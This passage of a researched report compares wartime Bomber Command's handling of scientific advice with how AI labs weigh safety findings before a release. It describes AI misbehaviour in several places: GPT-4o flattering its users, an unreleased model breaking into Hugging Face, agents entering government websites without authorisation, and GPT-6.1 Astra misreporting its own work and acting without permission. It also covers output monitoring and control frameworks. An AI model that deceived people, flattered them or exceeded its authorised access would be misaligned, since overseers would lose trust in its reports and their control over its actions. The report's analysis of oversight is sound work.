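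Dyson thought this access achieved little. Dickins was a civil servant without a reputation of his own, and Dyson accused him of telling Harris only what Harris wanted to hear. The most damaging story is in *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, a set of extracts from Dyson's 1979 memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*. A sergeant brought Dickins a map showing where the bombs had fallen in a raid on Frankfurt. Very few were inside the three-mile circle drawn around the aiming point. Dickins told her to change it to a five-mile circle before the map went to Harris.

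Dyson and his immediate superior, Reuben Smeed, wanted to remove two gun turrets from every bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. They calculated that the lighter, smoother aircraft would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. The gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. Dyson had also found that experienced crews were no safer than new ones, which suggested that skill at defending the aircraft no longer helped. By Dyson's account, Dickins never had the courage to press the idea on Harris, who might have listened and saved thousands of lives.

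Nobody tried it, so that number is a guess, and German pilots might have grown bolder against unarmed bombers. But the section's other work gives Dyson some support. Many squadrons believed that a fighter would turn away if the bomber fired first. The scientists compared two groups of squadrons and concluded that the group quicker to shoot had increased its risk of attack. They also found that a rear turret with room for 10,000 rounds needed no more than 3,000.

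The story of the Lancaster's escape hatch also comes from the memoir. Mike O'Loughlin, who shared Dyson's office, was angry that so few men got out of a Lancaster after it was hit. The official history also gives survival rates, based on the share of missing airmen who became prisoners of war.

| Aircraft | Escaped, according to the memoir | Taken prisoner, according to the official history |
|---|---|---|
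| American bombers, by day | 50% | not given |
| Halifax | 25% | 29% |
| Stirling | 25% | 17% |
| Lancaster | 15% | 11% |

The Lancaster comes last in both sets of figures. Dyson blamed its hatch, which was 22 inches wide, compared with 24 in the Halifax. A man had to squeeze through it in the dark, wearing a bulky flying suit and parachute harness. The Air Ministry historian gives several other possible reasons, including the narrow fuselage, a poor rear exit and a tendency to break up in the air. The official rate for the Stirling is much closer to the Lancaster's than to the Halifax's, which also suggests that the difference in hatch width cannot be the full explanation.

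According to Dyson, O'Loughlin fought a "lonely struggle" for two years before the command agreed to enlarge the hatch. He was not quite alone, because the section also suggested adding a new rear hatch and redesigning the others so that they would not jam. He and Dyson had arrived together in July 1943, so two years would have taken him to the summer of 1945, and the change must have come too late for nearly all the crews.

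### Checking Dyson against the files

Randall Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, found from the command's own papers that Harris often took scientific advice. In July 1942 the section reported on twelve attacks on Essen and argued that scattered bombing discouraged the weaker crews, who then scattered their bombs further. Harris ordered his groups to study the report and brief their crews from it before the next attack. Early in 1943 he acted on another report, about crews who could not recognise their targets. Dickins wrote that the commanders had always welcomed frank advice, even when they had not asked for it, though he was unlikely to write otherwise.

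Wakelam's best and most troubling example began in February 1944, when Dickins proposed new tactics to confuse the German fighters. Harris agreed within about two weeks, and the written instructions went out on 22 March. Eight days later the bombers flew to Nuremberg along a straight leg of some 250 miles, close to two of the beacons where German fighters gathered, with no diversionary raids. About 95 of the 795 did not come back. According to the official historian, the scientists had long worried about the command's stereotyped attacks, but headquarters would not change them until several bad losses had shown that the old tactics no longer worked.

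These papers refute the idea that Harris ignored his scientists, but they don't refute Dyson's complaint. Wakelam does not discuss the turrets or the hatch, and most of his examples concern better ways to do what Harris was already doing. In the interview *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson said that the command needed someone to tell it that its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did.

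Dyson's memory is not entirely reliable either. In 2006 he wrote that the section's greatest failure was not knowing that German fighters had guns that fired upwards into a bomber's belly. But in the 1979 memoir he had written that the section had a theory about such guns. His opinion of Dickins is also limited, because he was very junior and saw little of what passed between Dickins and Harris.

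### Which advice got through

Harris was quickest to accept advice that helped him do what he already wanted. When Dickins proposed using a few aircraft with Oboe to mark targets for the whole force, the air staff immediately gave the idea its strongest support. In 1943 Harris doubted that weaving to avoid anti-aircraft fire was worthwhile, and asked for an inquiry. The scientists found that it made little difference to the chance of being hit, and in May he told his groups to regard it as meaningless over a heavily defended target. In February 1944 he used the section's arithmetic to resist a plan to bomb railway yards, which he thought a poor use of his bombers.

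None of this embarrassed Harris, although the finding about weaving contradicted what many crews believed. The turret proposal would have implied that thousands of gunners were risking their lives for very little. Dyson's result on experience undermined a promise that the command used to keep up new crews' morale, and the command never accepted the result.

It also mattered who attended meetings. At Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, officers at a meeting without their scientists once chose to develop a 600-pound bomb, and the official historian thinks this was almost certainly a mistake. At Bomber Command, Dickins could talk to Harris whenever he liked, but Smeed and Dyson had to go through Dickins. A Sunday Soviet might have helped, because Rowe's custom would have let Smeed put the case against the turrets to Harris in person, and let Harris question a man who believed in it. But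 a civil servant might not have made that case in front of his own chief.

Jones had less to fear from Harris because he worked for the air staff in London. He could also count on Portal, Harris's superior, to ask about his reports. He told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that intelligence officers must have a voice independent of the operational staff, and recommended Dyson's memoir to anyone who doubted it. Dyson made a similar point about Patrick Blackett, who set up Coastal Command's research section. Blackett advised the commander he worked for, as Dickins did, but he was an eminent physicist with a university post to go back to, so he could threaten to resign. His section's early findings often contradicted air force doctrine. It found, for example, that crews set their depth charges to explode too deep to hurt a submarine on the surface. With shallower settings, better explosives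 and other improvements, the share of attacks on visible submarines that were lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944.

Independent scientists did not always win the argument, as Cherwell found with the klystron. Some safety measures achieved little even when the commander wanted them. Bomber Command's scientists believed that many aircraft burned because a single shot ignited the vapour in a partly empty fuel tank, and they wanted to fill the space with nitrogen. In a test, engineers fired one incendiary round into each of two such tanks, and both exploded. Discussions still continued until April 1943, when Bomber Command demanded nitrogen systems for all its four-engined aircraft. The first aircraft with the system flew on operations a year later, but it had defects, and the scheme had achieved little more by the end of the war.

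Harris could order new tactics in a letter, but nitrogen systems and wider hatches needed designers, factory time and aircraft that the command could spare. Agreeing with the scientists at a Sunday meeting could not have supplied these.

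## How do AI labs decide on a release, and where do safety researchers come in?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer decide together. Safety researchers at both companies run the tests and write the reports that these people rely on. But neither company's published rules give researchers a vote or mention a regular meeting where researchers can argue with the people who decide.

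Each company sets out the rules in its frontier safety framework, a published policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sets one threshold where a model could significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. It promises to filter dangerous requests to such models and to protect them better against theft. The first of these policies were voluntary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

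A framework describes formal powers but little of daily life in a lab. A chief executive may have lunch with junior researchers every week even if no policy mentions it, so the documents alone can't show that such contact doesn't happen.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and interprets any unclear wording in it. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

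The chief executive and the officer make their main formal decision on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all publicly available models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors.

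The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have to approve a report only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it has to approve the reviewers.

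Commenting on the draft is a safety researcher's best formal opportunity to object. The comments accompany the report, so an objection that the chief executive rejects can still reach the directors. Freeman Dyson had no such route at Bomber Command, where his case against the gun turrets went no further than the head of his section. But Anthropic does not specify which staff it asks for comments, or whether anybody has to answer them.

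Risk Reports may also come too late to stop a launch. They follow their own schedule, so customers may have been using a model for months before a report covers it. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy does not specify whether other staff comment on this analysis before publication.

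In at least one case, the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic used it to judge how far its models could automate AI research, for its Risk Report of February 2026. It relied on the survey because its newest models had done so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer distinguish between them, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People who work with a model every day may well know more about it than an outdated test can show. But a survey collects separate answers, and 16 is a small number for such an important judgment. The question would have suited a Sunday Soviet, where anyone who disagreed could have explained why.

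Anthropic has also published internal criticism. Its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) included reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR. A published review is harder to ignore than a remark in a meeting. However, no decision under the policy depended on the pilot report.

Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously through a separate channel, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient has to be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These measures help a researcher who has seen somebody skip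 a required step much more than one who thinks everybody followed the procedure but reached the wrong answer.

That second kind of disagreement has become more important since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and is clearly ahead of its competitors.

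Under the old policy, a researcher could point to a missing safeguard and a rule that required a pause. The new policy may be a sensible response to competition, but it means the researcher more often has to persuade two people that the risks outweigh the benefits. Those two people can still choose to wait. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

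For internal deployment, the policy mostly requires Anthropic to explain its decisions afterwards. Once the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The policy does not require a separate review before staff start using a model, though the officer's duty to approve deployment decisions may cover this. In practice Anthropic does have such a review, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process".

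### OpenAI

OpenAI has a standing committee for these decisions, the Safety Advisory Group. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for reviewing the evidence on each covered model and recommending what to do. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers significant AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) meant only for internal use, if they substantially extend what AI can do. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides.

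The group has much less power over the release itself. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decision when it needs one. OpenAI states that leadership can act without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the discussion.

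OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. This is a stronger formal check than Anthropic's framework provides for an ordinary release, although any company's board can normally overrule its chief executive. The check works only if the directors learn in time about a decision that may need reversing. OpenAI's framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", but does not require leadership to tell it whenever they overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

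OpenAI documents the reports sent to the group, and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company is carrying it out. The framework does not provide for members of the group to record a dissent, and it does not give the researchers who ran the tests a right to present the results in person.

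The organisation behind these rules may not be stable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A review committee depends on the people who produce its evidence, so disbanding the team would matter even if the committee's formal powers stayed the same.

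### Astra's route through OpenAI's process

Under the framework, OpenAI starts testing a model such as Astra with automated evaluations. For each one, it chooses in advance a score that it will treat as a sign of danger. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and give it the best available tools, because a determined criminal would try to get round the safeguards. The testers put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by human experts.

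A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that by 18 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

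Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and had put its largest training run on hold. The company also introduced monitoring that checks everything a model writes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost, and from 7 August it applied whenever Astra was using tools.

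On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The next document is a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Leadership then decides. OpenAI released the model that autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

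OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn whether leadership followed it.

The Astra case shows that a costly delay can follow an advisory process, but it is weaker evidence that the researchers' advice caused the delay. The break-in at Hugging Face was an embarrassment that any chief executive would have noticed even without that advice. The new monitoring was not running on the model responsible because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The release review would have come too late to help, because somebody had to judge how dangerous the model might be before testing it.

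In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August, two weeks before it gave Astra that rating, but appears to have judged the model under the 2025 version. It has since proposed moving some of the scrutiny earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and public release. Researchers would have a better chance of changing a decision at these earlier stages, when the company has usually promised less to customers.

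### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that labs' policies share, but the details vary widely. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to company councils. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, those that may review and approve the response to a dangerous capability include its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) A model that has reached a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

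A council that approves a plan has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But the framework does not specify how the councils vote, which one prevails if they disagree, or whether a chief executive can overrule them.

The table compares what the three labs have published. "Not specified" means the framework does not settle the matter, though the lab may have an unpublished practice.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
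|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits in the review? | Internal specialists, then other staff who comment | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | One or more company councils |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | The relevant council |
| Who can overrule? | Not specified for ordinary decisions; board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Leadership can overrule the group; the board can reverse leadership | Not specified |
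| Regular, or only when a model is ready? | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models; meetings not specified | For each covered deployment; regular meetings not specified | When a model nears or reaches a capability level; the AGI Safety Council also reviews the framework periodically |
| Can junior researchers speak to the decider? | In writing, if asked to comment; in person not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
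| Is dissent recorded? | Staff comments go to the board and Trust | The group's reasoning is recorded; individual dissent not specified | Not specified |

Microsoft and Meta have published too little to fill in most of the rows. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision. Employees can report concerns anonymously through the company's existing channels. Meta's framework from the same month is unusual in mentioning product teams. It left approval to a leadership team, after a review by research or product teams and, where needed, staff from other fields.

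### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they take risk assessments into account when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how their internal governance ensures that they carry out the framework. The law does not require a committee, a meeting or a veto.

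In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI promises to justify in writing why it accepts a model's remaining risk. The justification has to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This could be very useful to a safety researcher. If OpenAI has written that a release is acceptable as long as a certain filter works, a test that defeats the filter reopens the decision without anyone having to win the original argument again.

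SB 53 also protects employees who speak out if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

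Most safety researchers at a large lab probably qualify, but most arguments about a launch would not. A researcher who thinks the team needed another three weeks of testing usually cannot show a specific and substantial danger, because the tests that might have revealed it were not run. A quarterly report to directors is also slow when a launch is days away.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

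The European Union goes furthest in setting out how people inside a company should treat one another. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta has refused. Under the code's safety chapter, companies should assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks, and give those responsible enough resources. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary carries out this oversight for EU purposes.

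The chapter also calls for a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of its signs. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who report serious risks to the authorities. Rowe's meetings would have fit the first example well. But these are only examples, and a company could satisfy the chapter even if its junior researchers never met with the chief executive.

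### How close this comes to a joint forum

A joint forum would be a regular meeting of researchers, operational staff and people with the power to decide, and the labs already have several of the things it would need. Researchers' findings reach the decision-maker in writing, and at Anthropic and OpenAI it is clear who that person is. Both companies let many employees see at least part of the evidence. At Anthropic, at least 200 people receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Outside assessors have also begun to work inside OpenAI, as the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

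The framework does not let OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group block a release, and the leadership it advises appoints its members. Rowe's scientists could not block anything either, but they seldom needed to. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release has more use than they did for a veto, or for a colleague whose reappointment does not depend on the chief executive.

None of the three frameworks in the table sets a regular time for the researchers who ran the tests and the people who decide on a release to question each other, though such meetings may well take place. A researcher joining one of these companies could learn from its framework which report the chief executive will receive, but not whether anyone will ask the researcher to explain it. For the Sunday Soviets, by contrast, we have witnesses' memories of the conversations but no minutes.

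The role of product teams is also unclear. OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. To do that, the group has to know what a delay would disrupt, which customers are waiting, and whether a smaller release would satisfy them. The product team has this information, but the framework does not specify how the group should get it.

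## What has happened when safety findings met a launch date?

Safety findings have stopped some launches but not others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some of its expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. In September 2026 it cancelled a more capable model, planned for October, after its researchers found that the model misled users about what it had done.

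OpenAI knew of the doubts both times. In 2025 the doubts were only impressions, while the test scores were good and the trial users were satisfied. In 2026 the researchers could show that the model had become worse in two specific ways. Cancelling the model was also easier because OpenAI had released another strong one only weeks before.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update to GPT-4o went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or their own good. After the update, GPT-4o also endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It was one of the models in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality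 and helpfulness in about a year.

The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

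Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and checked for dangerous answers. It then ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of people using the old one. None of these tests measured sycophancy. The safety checks could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

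The automated tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had doubts, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It hasn't said who made the decision, and its account mentions no deadline.

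The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial. The trial was the product side's best evidence, but it was an especially poor guide in this case because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A more flattering model could have done even better, so the trial could not have revealed this fault, however many users took part.

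But "slightly off" is a weak reason to stop a launch. If every vague doubt could block an update, few would be released, and some of the blocked updates would have made the model safer. The testers needed somebody who could tell them what they were noticing. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks. Philip Dee's group at TRE had likewise seen no use for its radar echoes from towns. If the researchers had met the testers before the launch, one of them might have recognised the problem and suggested a quick test for it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two groups talked.

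Seven weeks before the update, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warned that a new company post on safety tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The April decision was not that extreme, but it still left the people with doubts to show that something was wrong, without requiring anyone to show that what made the testers uneasy was harmless.

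OpenAI then changed its review, promising to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. These changes make testers' doubts count for more, but they don't give testers the right to raise those doubts with the person who decides.

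### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

The closest documented attempt at a joint forum is the Deployment Safety Board, where Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models before release. OpenAI built the models, and Microsoft put them into products such as its search engine, Bing. The board connected the company that knew the models best with a company that had customers waiting for them. Most of the public evidence about the board concerns attempts to launch models without its review.

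In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the test in May 2026 when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She had worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI and left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She did not think the model itself was very risky, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she thought the company needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process once models became more powerful.

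Microsoft at first denied the story, telling *The New York Times* in 2024 that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had included some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

The second dispute was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, had to go to the board at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the legal team had cleared the model to skip the board. She said his statement was false, according to AI Directory.

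Both disputes were about whether the board would review a model, not about what the board concluded. Rowe rarely had this problem, but a product team that expects to hear "not yet" has a reason to decide that its launch doesn't need a review. So someone other than the person who wants to launch has to decide which launches the forum covers. On paper, OpenAI's current rules do this by having its Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases.

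The trial is not a neutral source, because Musk had founded a rival AI company, xAI, and was accusing OpenAI of betraying its original mission. His lawyers used testimony from Murati and other former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that building very advanced AI would probably take a lot of money. She also agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to AIChief. Neither concession answers the complaint about the board. Microsoft's confirmation makes the Indian case the stronger of the two, while the GPT-4 Turbo case depends more on Murati's word.

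### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's researchers found that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, and to using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

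Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. She said that a model that stops at every obstacle is lazy and not much use, but one that never stops may do things its user did not authorise. Developers have to find "the right line" between the two, she said (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*). The training that made the model more persistent may have made it too persistent.

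This is the clearest public case of researchers' findings stopping a launch at a major lab. It also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update that deception could block a release. OpenAI has not explained who made the final decision, whether the promise influenced it, or what its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

OpenAI had other reasons to cancel. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The announcement came the day before its conference for software developers and a meeting between AI executives and President Trump. If OpenAI had then launched a model that its own staff knew exceeded its instructions, the next incident would have been very hard to defend. An assistant that gives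 false reports of its work is also a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so customers would have complained about GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the trial users in 2025 had liked the flattering GPT-4o.

The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, and in the meantime it could sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company apparently tested the new model for a related fault. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Those ratings measure how much harm a model could do, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. A lab can therefore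 cancel one model and soon release another that is at least as dangerous if misused, provided it trusts the new one's behaviour and safeguards more.

The researchers won this argument because OpenAI's management let them. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, pointed out that the company, not a regulator, had still decided what was safe.

### Other launches that safety concerns delayed or restricted

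In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. In June Altman said that the research team had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. In July he postponed the model again, this time for more safety tests, and noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Before the release on 5 August, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, because a malicious user could do the same. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's High threshold. The second delay lasted less than four weeks and gave the researchers time to check this before the launch.

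In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a release instead of postponing it, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that a general release would also help attackers. That reason is plausible, and the restriction suited the danger because it gave defenders a head start. But selling an expensive model to a few large organisations first can also be good business, so the restriction alone doesn't show how much the safety researchers' advice influenced the decision.

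In each of these two decisions, and in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could name a particular danger and had an option short of giving up the technology. It could wait a few weeks, choose its customers or sell a different model. A researcher who has only a general fear about a new model, or who thinks the company should stop making stronger ones, is asking the company to give up much more.

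### What a delay costs

Labs now release models so often that a two-month delay can leave a company a generation behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called this pace "breakneck". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

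The companies compete on price as well as ability. OpenAI charges $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends to GPT-6.2 Astra, and $40 for every million that the model writes. That is 20 per cent less than it charged for GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for about two months. The company also advertised that the new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that Fable's result left out nine of the tasks. Even if the true gap is smaller, a product manager can estimate the cost of continuing to sell the older model, while a safety researcher usually can't say how many accidents another month of testing would prevent.

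Safety teams also compete with product teams for computers and staff. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future, far more capable AI. The team received only about 1 or 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Companies can also fix a launch date before they finish testing. In 2024 an OpenAI employee told *The Washington Post* that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

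Releasing or using an unsafe model is also expensive, but the costs come later. By October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, on searching 50 petabytes of records for things its agents might have done without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A researcher who could have predicted that expense would have been able to make the case for safety to the finance department in financial terms.

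### What staff said in late 2026

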